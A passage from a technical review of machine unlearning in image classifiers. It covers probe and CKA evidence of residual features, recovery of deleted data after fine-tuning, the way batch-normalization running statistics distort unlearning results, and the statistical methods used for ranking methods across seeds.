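Yong and colleagues also compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each pair of images is in one network's features and compares those similarities with another network's. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match. They used ten retrained networks as references and one more to see how closely independent retraining runs agree. SSD, one of the methods they tested, shrinks weights that matter especially to the forget set. Amnesiac relabels the images to be forgotten, and POUR-P projects the features just before the final layer.

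| Model | Output accuracy on airplanes (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Excess over retraining | CKA with retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | +53.1 | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | +0.9 | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | +25.1 | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | +29.5 | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | +38.2 | 0.63 |

SCRUB came closest to retraining under the probe, but by CKA it was further from retraining than the original network was. POUR-P had the largest probe excess but the best CKA of the four methods. A method can improve on one measure without improving on the other because a probe measures how well one boundary separates a class, whereas CKA depends on the arrangement of all the images. None of the four had a forget-set CKA within the range that independent retraining runs produced.

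### Recovery after fine-tuning

The probe needs the forgotten images and their labels. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) restored a network's accuracy on forgotten images without using any of them.

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose 500 atypical airplane photographs to delete, a tenth of the class. Networks usually misclassify these photographs unless trained on them, and a network retrained without them classified just under half correctly. SCRUB, random labels and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the features of forgotten examples away from their original values, also brought forget accuracy to near 50%. They then fine-tuned every network on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the deleted photographs rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks and stayed at about 50% in the retrained one.

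The retrained network went through the same fine-tuning, so learning more about airplanes in general cannot explain the recovery. Something specific to the deleted photographs must have survived in the weights. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on test images, which none of the networks had seen before. They found the same pattern with ResNet-34 and on CIFAR-100.

The test only works on atypical images. A retrained network already recognizes nearly all typical or randomly chosen images, so accuracy on them can hardly rise. The random forget sets that many studies use would therefore not have exposed the problem.

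Siddiqui and colleagues found that recovery was strongest in networks whose weights had moved the least from the original, measured by straight-line distance. SCRUB, random labels and Circuit Breakers all made small changes. Fine-tuning with strong weight decay moved the weights further and resisted recovery better, while fine-tuning without such a penalty did not produce forgetting. When they averaged the weights of two networks in different proportions, accuracy collapsed partway between the original and retrained networks, but not between the original and SCRUB. This suggests that SCRUB had stayed in the same low-loss region as the original. Further training on the retain set could then lead back towards the original solution, which also fits the deleted images.

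Several methods that force the weights to move were designed to test the link. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is 20 times as much as in the damped Newton test on ResNet-18. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. A third method created a barrier of high loss between the two networks but moved the weights less. It was less effective, so distance seems to predict resistance better than a barrier does.

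A large distance between two networks' weights does not prove deletion, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. In the two-weight model f = ab, for example, different values of a and b can give the same product. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy, so some of their resistance may have come from general damage to the network.

In another relearning test, Yong and colleagues gave each network five airplane images and counted the epochs until it recognized 90% of airplanes in the test set. Seven of ten retrained networks reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs and kept much higher accuracy on the other classes. Amnesiac never reached 90%, despite its high probe accuracy. SCRUB took only four or five epochs, but by then its accuracy on the retained classes was zero, so it had not regained a useful ability to distinguish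 airplanes from other classes.

Forgotten classes can also return when a later request removes a different class. Hatami and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 classes one at a time from their five-layer network. After SalUn had removed airplanes and then automobiles, accuracy was 0% on automobiles but averaged 45.7% over the two classes, so accuracy on airplanes had returned to about 91%. Random labelling had the same problem. The random labels given to automobile images may have included "airplane", which would have raised that label's score again while the features for airplanes were still intact. Resetting the final layer and fine-tuning on retained images kept accuracy on both classes at 0%.

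### Why equal outputs can diverge

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show that a single training step can separate two networks that currently give the same outputs. Write each network as f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) and update only the head W on one example x_i. The output for another image x_j then changes by

−η (φ(x_i) · φ(x_j)) g_i

where η is the step size and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Since the outputs are equal, g_i is the same in both networks, but the inner product of the features may differ.

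For example, suppose a retrained network has features (1, 0) for a couch and (0, 1) for a bed, with head weights (2, 2). An unlearned network has features (1, 0) for both images and head weights (2, 0). Both networks output 2 for both images. One training step on the couch image then adds half of its feature vector to each head. The weights become (2.5, 2) and (2.5, 0), and both networks output 2.5 for the couch. For the bed, the retrained network still outputs 2, but the unlearned one outputs 2.5.

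The general result adds up the squared disagreement after a step on each example in turn, divided by η²‖g_i‖². If K is the matrix of all inner products φ(x_i) · φ(x_j), the total is exactly

‖K_retrained − K_unlearned‖²

In the example, the two matrices differ by 1 in two entries, so the total is 2. Outputs remain equal after every possible step only if the matrices are identical. Two linear heads on the same fixed features always have the same matrix, so their outputs cannot diverge in this way.

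### Deletion can require new features

Unlearning can require adding a feature to a network. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which the retrained network has a feature that the original network never learned.

Every input in the construction contains a shortcut, a number that always has the same sign as the label y = ±1. It also contains two numbers whose product has the same sign as the label in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the product has size 0.01 in the retain set and 0.99 in the forget set. The retain set then contributes 99% × 0.01 to the average signal and the forget set contributes −1% × 0.99, so the two cancel. A network trained on all the data gets no overall signal from the product and learns only the shortcut.

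Without the forget set, nothing cancels the signal from the product. In the paper's small quadratic network, the product feature then grows so much faster than the shortcut that the shortcut is negligible by comparison after long training. This happens however small the forget set is, because the sizes in the construction adjust to keep the two signals balanced.

Random labels cannot reproduce this change. With random labels, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product feature's approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the forget set's share of the data. This limit is 49.5 for a 1% forget set. Adding fine-tuning on the retain set does not change the limit. Under retraining, the ratio approaches zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining if the shortcut is strong or the initial weights are small.

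The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Real forget sets rarely cancel a pattern in the retain set so exactly, and the limits require very long training. Dolgova and colleagues expect that some deletions leave the learned features essentially unchanged.

### Feature recovery in ViT-Tiny and ResNet-56

To look for missing features in real networks, the researchers removed one class from each of the 20 broader categories in CIFAR-100, a fifth of the training data. The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained 20 networks of each kind, retrained and unlearned, with different random seeds and identified the main patterns in how the features varied across images. Their feature discrepancy measures how many of the retrained networks' patterns have no close match in the unlearned networks,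 with more weight on stronger patterns.

They then froze each network and trained a new head to recognize 102 kinds of flower. The table compares each method's average gap from a retrained model in retain, forget and test accuracy with its feature discrepancy on the flower images. LTD is the teacher-based method from *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, AMUN is an adversarial method, and Representation Unlearning changes the features directly.

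| Method | Average accuracy gap (points) | Feature discrepancy | Flower accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Unlearning | 1.0 | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.1 | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| LTD | 2.5 | 0.099 | 85.5 |
| SalUn | 3.5 | 0.134 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.0 | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| Random labels | 4.3 | 0.160 | 75.5 |
| AMUN | 4.6 | 0.151 | 78.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 38.6 | 0.050 | 89.7 |
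| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 90.3 |

Influence unlearning has the worst accuracy gap but the smallest feature discrepancy. It had hardly changed the original network, which had a discrepancy of 0.049 and still recognized every forgotten training image. Its small discrepancy means that the original features worked about as well on flowers as the retrained ones. On the forgotten images, its features stayed close to the original network's instead of moving towards those of the retrained networks.

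The two rankings are much more alike for the other seven methods, where the main change is that NegGrad+ drops from second to fifth. Representation Unlearning ranks first on both measures in the table, but it had the largest feature discrepancy of all eight methods on the forget set. A ranking by features therefore depends on which images the researcher uses to compare the features.

Replacing the head hides most of these differences. When Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on the retain set alone, forget accuracy was zero for every method, including influence unlearning, which had started at 100%. Influence unlearning then had a test accuracy of 70.3%, half a percentage point below retraining. A network that had kept nearly all its original features could therefore pass the usual accuracy tests for removing a class, because its new head was never trained on the deleted labels.

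The differences returned when the new head also trained on half of the forgotten images. Networks with a larger feature discrepancy on the forget set were generally further from retraining, except for the original network and influence unlearning, which formed a separate group. To test whether the features caused the gap, Dolgova and colleagues copied missing patterns from retrained networks into unlearned ones. This recovered most of SalUn's lost accuracy on flowers, whereas adding random patterns did not. Because the repair needs a retrained network, it can diagnose a problem but doesn't reduce the computation needed to unlearn.

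Results were broadly similar on ResNet-56, which is closer in architecture to ResNet-18. Methods with similar accuracies could produce networks with quite different features, both after the removal of the 20 classes and after a smaller deletion. The smaller forget set, 4.6% of the training images, consisted of sea animals with blue borders and plants with green borders. These images were chosen because the network could use border colour as a shortcut.

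Independently retrained ViT-Tiny networks resembled each other much more closely than any unlearned network resembled them, but retrained ResNet-56 networks varied so much that a network unlearned with AMUN was at least as similar to a chosen reference as another retrained network was. Architecture may not be the only reason, because the transformer started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and the ResNet started from scratch. An evaluator who compares the features of a ResNet trained from scratch with those of a single retrained network could easily mistake ordinary variation for success or failure.

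### Which layers hold the residue

Hatami and colleagues designed DAMP to change a network's later layers most, on the assumption that these layers contain most of what the network learns about a class. DAMP edits the weights directly, without gradient steps. It divides ResNet-18 into five stages: the first convolution and the four groups of layers that follow.

At each stage, DAMP averages the features of every class. It splits the average of the forgotten class into a part that some combination of the retained averages can reproduce and a remainder, then scales the remainder to length 1. If q is the resulting direction and W holds the weights of the next layer, the edit is

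W′ = W(I − α q qᵀ)

This weakens the next layer's response to q by a fraction α. For example, if the only retained average is (1, 0) and the forgotten one is (3, 4), then q is (0, 1). With α = 0.9, a row of weights (2, 5) becomes (2, 0.5).

The strength of the edit at stage ℓ is

α = (2a − 1) · ℓ/5

where a is the accuracy of a probe that separates forgotten from retained images, and α is zero if a is below 0.5. If a were 0.9 at every stage, α would rise from 0.16 at the first to 0.8 at the last. On ResNet-18, this removed a CIFAR-10 class completely and kept 86.2% accuracy on the others, compared with 86.0% for retraining. Weaker edits left some forget accuracy, and stronger ones did more damage to the retained classes.

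The result is only indirect evidence that the residue is in the later layers, because the factor ℓ/5 makes the later edits larger even if the probe works equally well in every layer. The strongest edit also changes the weights of the final layer, which could by itself account for much of the drop in forget accuracy. On the five-layer network, Hatami and colleagues did find that the deep features resembled those of a retrained network more closely after DAMP than after several other methods. The schedule does not transfer automatically to every architecture. For a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, Hatami and colleagues manually raised every α by 3.

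Their comparison with SalUn also needs caution. It reports that SalUn's accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes was 64% on ResNet-18, 22 points below retraining. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports 93% for the same architecture and dataset, less than two points below retraining. Different settings are more likely to explain the gap than a basic incompatibility between SalUn and ResNet-18.

Yong and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing features at four depths of ResNet-18. At the first three, the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with one retrained without airplanes, so removing that class from the training data had changed those features little. The unlearning methods differed most in the features just before the final layer, but Boundary Shrink, which moves the decision boundaries around the forgotten class, and UNSIR also damaged the earlier features. The comparison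 used only one retrained network as its reference.

Both studies removed whole classes, and the traces of individual photographs may lie elsewhere in the network. Thousands of images share the features of a class, while an atypical photograph may depend on details that the network memorized separately. Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far the weights of the whole network moved, so their results don't show which layers matter most for preventing the recovery of such images.

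## Batch normalization: a source of error that linear heads and plain MLPs lack

Besides its 11 million weights, a ResNet-18 stores 9,600 running statistics, one mean and one variance for each of the 4,800 channels in its batch normalization layers. Gradient steps don't change these statistics, but the network uses them for every prediction. If they no longer match the weights after unlearning, accuracy on the forget set or the test set can change for reasons unrelated to how much of the forget set's influence remains in the weights.

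### How the layers work

For a channel with activation x, a batch normalization layer outputs

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Gradient descent learns γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. At inference this would make the label of one photograph depend on the other photographs in its batch, so the layer uses the running averages instead. Every training batch updates them:

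μ_run ← (1 − m) μ_run + m μ_batch

The variance follows the same rule, and m is often 0.1. *Diagnosing Batch Normalization in Class Incremental Learning* (2022) points out that the running averages describe the whole training set only if all batches come from the same distribution. Unlearning methods that process the forget set separately often violate this assumption.

Batch normalization updates its running statistics in the forward pass, when the network computes its outputs, so the update needs neither labels nor a loss. *This dataset does not exist* (2019) treats the weights and the statistics as two kinds of parameter, and adapts the statistics to new data by passing unlabelled images through the network without backpropagation. A network's predictions depend on these statistics as well as on its weights.

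### A prediction that flips while the weights stay fixed

Take one channel with γ = 1 and β = 0, and ignore ε. The network predicts "cat" if the channel's output is positive and "dog" otherwise. Over the training set the channel has mean 4 and variance 4, so an image with activation 5 gives (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5, and the network predicts "cat".

Now the network, in training mode, processes batches from a forget set whose mean activation is 7. The step size is zero, so the weights don't change. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the stored variance stays at 4.

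| Forget batches processed | Stored mean | Output for the image | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.50 | cat |
| 1 | 4.30 | 0.35 | cat |
| 4 | 5.03 | −0.02 | dog |
| 40 | 6.96 | −0.98 | dog |

One class of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, which fit in 40 batches of 128. A single pass over such a forget set replaces more than 98% of the old running average.

### Batches from a single class

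Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *PURGE*, ran into this problem while debugging. Their method removes a class by pushing the network's outputs on the forget set towards its average prediction on retained images. If a forget step would increase the retain loss, the method first removes the part of the step that conflicts with the retain gradient. In early runs on CIFAR-10, test accuracy collapsed to 21.6% within a few hundred iterations because single-class forget batches were overwriting the running statistics. The gradient correction could not prevent this because it only affects gradient steps, and the statistics change in the forward pass.

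The remedy was to put every batch normalization layer in evaluation mode during unlearning, so that it normalizes with the stored statistics and stops updating them. Jawandhia and colleagues report that this fixed the collapse immediately, but don't give that run's accuracy after the change. They also note that papers rarely document the problem, although it could affect any method that uses single-class batches. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (2022) had already advised care when unlearning from models with batch normalization and left a proper treatment to later work.

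Batch normalization statistics computed from a single class reduce accuracy most on that class. Saffarini, in *Testing the "Benign Running Statistics" Hypothesis*, replaced the stored statistics of trained networks with those of a single class, without changing the weights. On a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.4% when the statistics came from a different class than the test images, but 3.5% when they came from the same class. The example above suggests why. If cats have an average activation of 7 and the stored mean becomes 7, the average cat gets an output of zero, and the channel no longer helps to identify cats.

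A linear probe on the altered features still had at least 99.7% accuracy, so the features still contained the information about the class. A method that processes the forget class in training mode can therefore drive forget accuracy towards zero partly by corrupting the batch normalization statistics. At the output, this looks like forgetting, much as a change to the final layer does. The damage also builds up with depth. Replacing the statistics of one layer at a time caused drops that added up to 29 points, while replacing all of them at once caused a drop of 87 points.

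### Frozen statistics can also fail

Evaluation mode works because the gradient steps then act on the same function that the network computes at inference. Letting the network normalize with batch statistics during unlearning without updating its running statistics is much riskier. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, tested this with VGG-16-BN, a plain convolutional network with batch normalization, on photographs of house numbers. They ran each method twice, with and without updates to the running statistics, and obtained pairs of networks with identical weights. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

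| Method | Statistics updated | Statistics frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.7 | 86.2 |
| Random labels on selected weights, as in SalUn | 88.8 | 13.0 |

Fine-tuning never passes a forget image through the network, so forget images in the batches cannot explain its loss of 9.5 points. The weights had changed, and the old batch normalization statistics no longer described the activations. Relabelling caused a larger drop and also changed the weights much more.

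### Recalculating the statistics

A researcher can easily test whether the statistics distort a result by keeping the weights fixed, passing retained images through the network and calculating new means and variances. Any change in accuracy must then come from the statistics. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) shows that the usual running average can be inaccurate and discusses an exact calculation over many images as an alternative. Shen and Li use the exact calculation and work through the layers in order, because the input to each layer depends on the statistics of the layers before it.

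In *The BatchNorm Illusion*, Kalani, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied such a recalculation to nine unlearning methods, using networks they had trained themselves. According to Shen and Li, forget accuracy changed by up to 78 points, enough to reverse the conclusion that a network had forgotten the data. The effect disappeared in a control network without normalization. The recalculation didn't change the weights, so they must still have contained whatever the network needed to recognize the forgotten images. Unlike a linear probe, this test doesn't train a new classifier on the forgotten labels.

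### An audit of released networks

Shen and Li asked whether the same problem affects results published by other researchers. They took networks from two public collections and kept the 263 that reproduced their published accuracies to within two percentage points. For 221 of these, all ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 models from the MU-Bench collection, they recalculated the statistics ten times, each time with a new sample of retained images and new random crops.

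A network counted as displaced only if its accuracy rose by more than 1.2 points in all ten recalculations. This margin was based on the typical variation between random seeds in the collection. A network whose true shift was exactly 1.2 points would pass this test about once in a thousand times. On forget accuracy, 47 of the 221 networks were displaced, by a median of 2.2 points. The counts were 39 for retain accuracy and 40 for test accuracy. The forget accuracy count rises to 56 with a margin of 1.0 points and falls to 31 with a margin of 1.5.

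Averaging over a method's networks hides much of this movement. On CIFAR-100, the 45 networks unlearned with NegGrad moved by less than a point on average, which is statistically equivalent to no shift under the chosen margin, but eight of them were displaced. Twelve of the 18 Bad Teacher networks were also displaced, while none of the eight random-label networks were. Shen and Li also looked for a shortcut to identify the affected networks in advance, such as the distance of the weights from the original, but found none that worked across methods.

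The other collection contains ResNet-18 networks from which one CIFAR-10 class had been removed, as well as retrained networks, which allow a direct comparison. CF-k fine-tunes only the last few layers, and AdvNegGrad is related to NegGrad+. Each row covers ten networks, one for each deleted class.

| Method | Average change in accuracy on retained classes (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
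| Retrained | +0.01 | 0.07 |
| CF-k | +0.05 | 0.07 |
| AdvNegGrad | +1.92 | 0.73 |
| SSD | +11.38 | 20.14 |

Recalculating the batch-norm statistics barely changes the accuracy of the retrained networks, whose statistics already come from the retain set, but it raises AdvNegGrad's accuracy by almost two points. A published comparison of AdvNegGrad with retraining therefore makes AdvNegGrad look about two points less accurate than its weights allow. Most of SSD's average gain comes from three badly damaged networks, one of which regained 58.6 points. SSD does no further training, so its statistics probably describe activations that the network no longer produces.

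Few published verdicts depend on these shifts. Under MU-Bench, a network passes if its forget accuracy is within five points of its test accuracy. One Bad Teacher network passed with a gap of 4.1 points but failed after recalculation, when the gap was 5.7. Across both collections, 12 verdicts changed when judged against the published figures, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. But recalculation can move accuracy by about 0.7 points even when a network has unlearned nothing, and only four of the changes exceeded that amount. Two of those four held in all ten recalculations.

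The order of the methods was even more stable. Of the 32 pairs of methods that Shen and Li compared, none changed places on forget accuracy and three did on test accuracy. In these collections, running statistics are therefore a poor explanation for a large change in ranking, though they could change the order of methods that are a point or two apart.

### Stale statistics or surviving data?

Running statistics that include the forget set retain a trace of deleted data, but the one-channel example suggests that this trace should usually contribute little to the shifts. If the forget set is 2% of the data and has a mean of 7, removing it lowers the overall mean from 4 to 3.94, and the output for the image rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Changing the weights without updating the statistics can have a much larger effect. If unlearning doubles the weights leading into the channel, the image's activation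 becomes 10, the mean 8 and the standard deviation 4. With fresh statistics the output is still (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5, but with the old ones it is (10 − 4)/2 = 3.

Shen and Li tested the two explanations on 20 networks, the ten most displaced and ten of the least displaced. They recalculated the statistics from equally sized sets of images that shared a core of retained images. The remaining images came from either the retain set or the forget set. Using forget images in their natural proportion changed forget accuracy by an average of 0.015 points, and including the whole forget set changed it by 0.057. No network's forget accuracy changed by as much as half a point.

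They also measured how far the stored statistics were from recalculated ones. All 20 networks lay outside the range expected from retrained networks, some much further than others. The CF-k result agrees with this. CF-k keeps the original statistics, which still include the deleted class, but its weights change little and recalculation has almost no effect.

The experiment with mixed images is weaker evidence about class removal. MU-Bench's rule suits forget sets drawn at random, and a random sample has nearly the same mean and variance as the rest of the data, so swapping such images should change little. In the PURGE collapse, the problem was that the batches contained only the forget class. The CF-k result is reassuring only when the forget class supplies a tenth of the data behind the batch-normalization statistics and the rest is ordinary.

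Staleness could also be a by-product of how far the weights have moved. Shen and Li tested this by running three methods at six strengths on VGG-16-BN, again pairing networks with identical weights, one with updated statistics and one with frozen statistics. They compared a method that mixes forget and retained images with one that uses only retained images. When the weights had moved equally far, freezing the statistics hurt the mixed method by about 34 points more (interval 21 to 46), so distance alone doesn't explain the effect. But most of the frozen networks in this comparison were too damaged to deploy, and the only closely matched pair that stayed usable was too insensitive to settle the question.

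It is still unclear why some methods end up with staler statistics than others. Shen and Li classified the methods from their code before looking at the shifts. Methods that updated the statistics on batches containing forget images moved by 1.9 points on average, compared with 0.03 for those that never did. This seems to implicate the forget images, but these methods also train on conflicting objectives, so their weights and statistics may change differently during training.

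### Seventy-eight points or two?

Both studies found that the batch normalization statistics alone can change a result. The sizes of the changes they report differ mainly because they examined different networks. Kalani and colleagues trained their own, whereas the main audit counted only released networks that had passed their collection's test. Shen and Li also found changes of tens of points among networks that failed. An unlearning run that mishandles the statistics can therefore produce a change as large as the larger figure, but the smaller figure is a better guide to published networks that meet the usual standard.

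The measured changes also mean different things. A large rise in forget accuracy, as in the Kalani study, is evidence that unlearning had hidden the data's influence on the network rather than removed it. In the audit's class-removal networks, recalculation restored accuracy on the retained classes, while accuracy on the deleted class stayed at zero. The earlier measurements had therefore overstated the damage those methods did to the retained classes, but not how well they forgot the deleted class.

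The audit may understate the problem in current practice because it excludes SalUn, whose procedure suffered most in the VGG-16-BN experiment. The audit left SalUn out because most of its networks did not reproduce their published forget accuracy. Passing the test also does not guarantee quality. In the VGG-16-BN experiment, gradient ascent produced undefined weights for four of five seeds, yet these networks passed because their accuracy was equally poor on forget and test images. However, when Shen and Li trained a new set of CIFAR-100 networks close to the pass mark, 20 of 45 were displaced, one by 13 points, but no verdict changed.

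An auditor who wants to know how the deployed network behaves can reasonably test it as its developer released it, statistics included. The case for using the released statistics is weaker when the question is what the weights still contain, because anyone who has the weights and some suitable images can recalculate the statistics in minutes. Shen and Li regard recalculation as a second convention rather than a correction, and recommend reporting accuracy with both the released and the recalculated statistics.

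The choice of images for recalculating the statistics also affects accuracy. MU-Bench trained its networks on randomly cropped images. When Shen and Li recalculated the statistics from the centred crops used for testing, a network that had unlearned nothing lost 2.6 points of test accuracy, but it lost only 0.1 points when they used random crops. Their first analysis contained this mistake, and correcting it reduced the largest average shift from 5.0 to 2.5 points. Few papers give enough information to check for such errors. Of 19 unlearning papers that compared a network using batch normalization with a retrained one, only four mentioned the normalization statistics at all.

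### Which architectures are exempt

Linear heads and plain MLPs have no running statistics. An MLP with batch normalization does, and it can fail in the same way as a ResNet. A linear head on top of a frozen ResNet-18 is safe only if the ResNet is in evaluation mode. In training mode, every forward pass would update the statistics and alter the supposedly fixed features, even though the ResNet's weights stayed the same.

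Layer normalization, which most transformers use, computes its mean and variance separately for each input and keeps no running statistics. Group normalization does the same for groups of channels, so a ResNet can be normalized without running statistics. The substitution did not affect Saffarini's control networks with group normalization. Language models generally use layer normalization or a close variant, so none of these results apply to them.

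Batch normalization is also harmless where inference bypasses it. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes an image-retrieval model that has batch-normalization layers only in its head. Turning off one training step changed the core weights by 1.3% of their norm and the head's running statistics by 74%. But retrieval uses the features from just before those layers, so changing every stored mean and variance left the features bit-for-bit identical.

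Exempt networks can still depend on other stored values that come from data. For example, a network converted to 8-bit arithmetic needs a scale for the activations at each point, and developers usually set these scales by running sample images through the network. Shen and Li recalculated the scales from retained images for 71 ResNet-50 networks and 47 transformers, and none of the 118 moved past the 1.2-point margin.

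## How to tell a real change of ranking from noise

Stale running statistics can shift a network's accuracy by a percentage point or two, which is enough to swap the ranks of two closely matched methods. A different random seed, forget set or step size can do the same. Before crediting a new ranking to the architecture, a researcher needs to know how much the ranking varies when the architecture stays fixed.

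### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of methods, check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If C pairs agree and D pairs are reversed, then for n methods

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. The table ranks five methods on a linear head and on ResNet-18. The numbers, which are invented, are average gaps to retraining in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

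| Method | Gap on linear head | Rank | Gap on ResNet-18 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton update | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 1 | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 2 | 3.0 ± 0.9 | 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 3 | 3.4 ± 0.9 | 2 |
| Random labels | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 4 | 8.0 ± 1.0 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 5 | 12.0 ± 2.0 | 5 |

Five methods make ten pairs. The Newton update now ranks below fine-tuning and NegGrad+, so two pairs are reversed and Kendall's τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

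Chance could easily produce agreement this good. If the order on ResNet-18 were unrelated to the order on the head, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely. One of them has no reversed pairs, four have one and nine have two (On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*), so 14 of the 120 agree at least this well. A two-sided test also counts the 14 orders that disagree at least as strongly, which gives a p-value of 28/120, or 0.23.

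With five methods, a single reversed pair gives Kendall's tau a p-value of 0.08, so only identical or completely opposite orders get below the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight methods, two orders can differ in five of the 28 pairs and still give a p-value of 0.03, with a tau of 0.64. A small p-value shows that the two orders are related, but they may still differ, and a large one does not show that the order changed.

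Tau also ignores the sizes of the gaps. In the table, the Newton update beats fine-tuning by 0.2 points on the linear head but trails it by 3.0 points on ResNet-18. This 3.2-point change has an interval of about ±1.3 if the four errors are independent. So although the p-value for tau is 0.23, there is strong evidence that the Newton update does relatively worse on ResNet-18. The same tau could come from two swaps between methods a tenth of a point apart, which would be no evidence of a real change. A comparison of five methods therefore has to report the gaps and their intervals as well as the ranks.

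### Ties on easy models

The first three intervals on the linear head overlap so much that the experiment can't rank those methods, though this doesn't prove that they are equally good. A version of Kendall's tau called tau-b allows for ties. It divides C − D by the square root of the product of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. If the three methods count as tied on the head, both reversals disappear, and the seven untied pairs that remain there all agree with ResNet-18. Tau-b is then 7/√(7 × 10) = 0.84.

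Ties also affect the p-value. SciPy's *Kendall's tau test* explains that the Python library approximates it when there are ties, but that a researcher can get the exact value by trying every possible pairing of the two rankings. In the example, the exact p-value is 12/120, or 0.10.

If all five methods on the linear head are within noise of retraining, every pair is tied and tau-b is undefined because its denominator is zero. The order on the head then can't be used to predict the order on ResNet-18, even if a results table lists the methods from first to last.

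Easy datasets have the same effect on deep networks. Cadet and colleagues score each method by its relative differences from a retrained model, summed over the retain, forget and test sets. For ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, gradient ascent scored 0.04 and every other method that produced usable models scored at most 0.01. The original model, with no unlearning, also scored 0.01. On CIFAR-100, the original model scored 0.85 and the methods ranged from 0.04 to 1.61, so the ranking there is informative.

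Ranks alone don't show how far apart the methods' scores are, so Cadet and colleagues sort methods with similar scores into best, average and worst groups. The groups still depend on the dataset. The average group's mean score on pictures of clothing was 0.05, closer to retraining than the best group's 0.09 on CIFAR-100.

### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

Two random seeds affect the result of an unlearning experiment. The training seed determines the original model's initial weights and the order of its batches, and the unlearning seed determines the random choices made during unlearning. Researchers often train one original model and unlearn it several times, which varies only the unlearning seed. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variation this practice misses.

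They trained ResNet-18 from scratch with 75 training seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every resulting model. The tasks were to remove a whole class from CIFAR-100, a whole class from CIFAR-20 (which groups the same images into 20 broad classes), or one of the finer classes within a broad class. Each task used five forget classes. The methods included random labels, UNSIR, SSD and Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate a randomly initialized one on the forget set.

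With I training seeds and J unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average result is

(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

More unlearning runs shrink only the second term, so with a single original model the first term stays at its full size.

The table applies this formula to the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report for forget accuracy. All errors are standard errors in percentage points. The apparent error is the standard error a researcher would calculate from ten runs on one original model, which leaves out the variation between original models.

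| Method and task | Apparent error, one original | Actual error, one original | Actual error, ten originals with one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher, whole class | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| UNSIR, whole class | 1.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| SSD (corrected), whole class | 0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Random labels, finer class | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

For UNSIR, the usual practice understates the error by a factor of four. Two methods five points apart could look clearly different, yet their ranking could reverse when the test is repeated with another original model.

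SSD itself makes no random choices, so repeating it on the same model always gives the same result. The published code varied between runs because it averaged gradients over each batch before squaring them, which made the result depend on how the images were shuffled. Lanyon and colleagues corrected this but did not retune SSD, so unsuitable settings may account for part of its very large variance.

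The unlearning seed sometimes causes more variation than the training seed. It accounted for most of the variation when random labels were used to forget a subclass. When the same method removed a whole class, forget accuracy hardly varied. Estimating forget accuracy to within one point either way after removing a whole class took an average of 12 training seeds for Bad Teacher and 184 for UNSIR. Recommended sample sizes like these are only rough guides, because the variances differed greatly between forget classes.

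These figures describe each method separately. If two methods start from the same original models, some of the variation between those models may affect both methods equally and cancel out when their results are subtracted. A linear head with weight decay has only one minimum, so one fully trained original model is enough for it, but ResNet-18 needs more than one.

Small differences can also grow during unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with four seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then widened steadily. Models with different training histories also diverged at every learning rate tested. A method that takes many steps may therefore need more seeds than one that takes a single step.

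The choice of forget examples also adds variation. *RULER* repeated its tests with five draws of the forget set and retrained the reference model for each. Across draws, the standard deviation of one of its scores reached 0.112 when the forget set had 12 examples or fewer, but was at most 0.015 with 1,000 or more.

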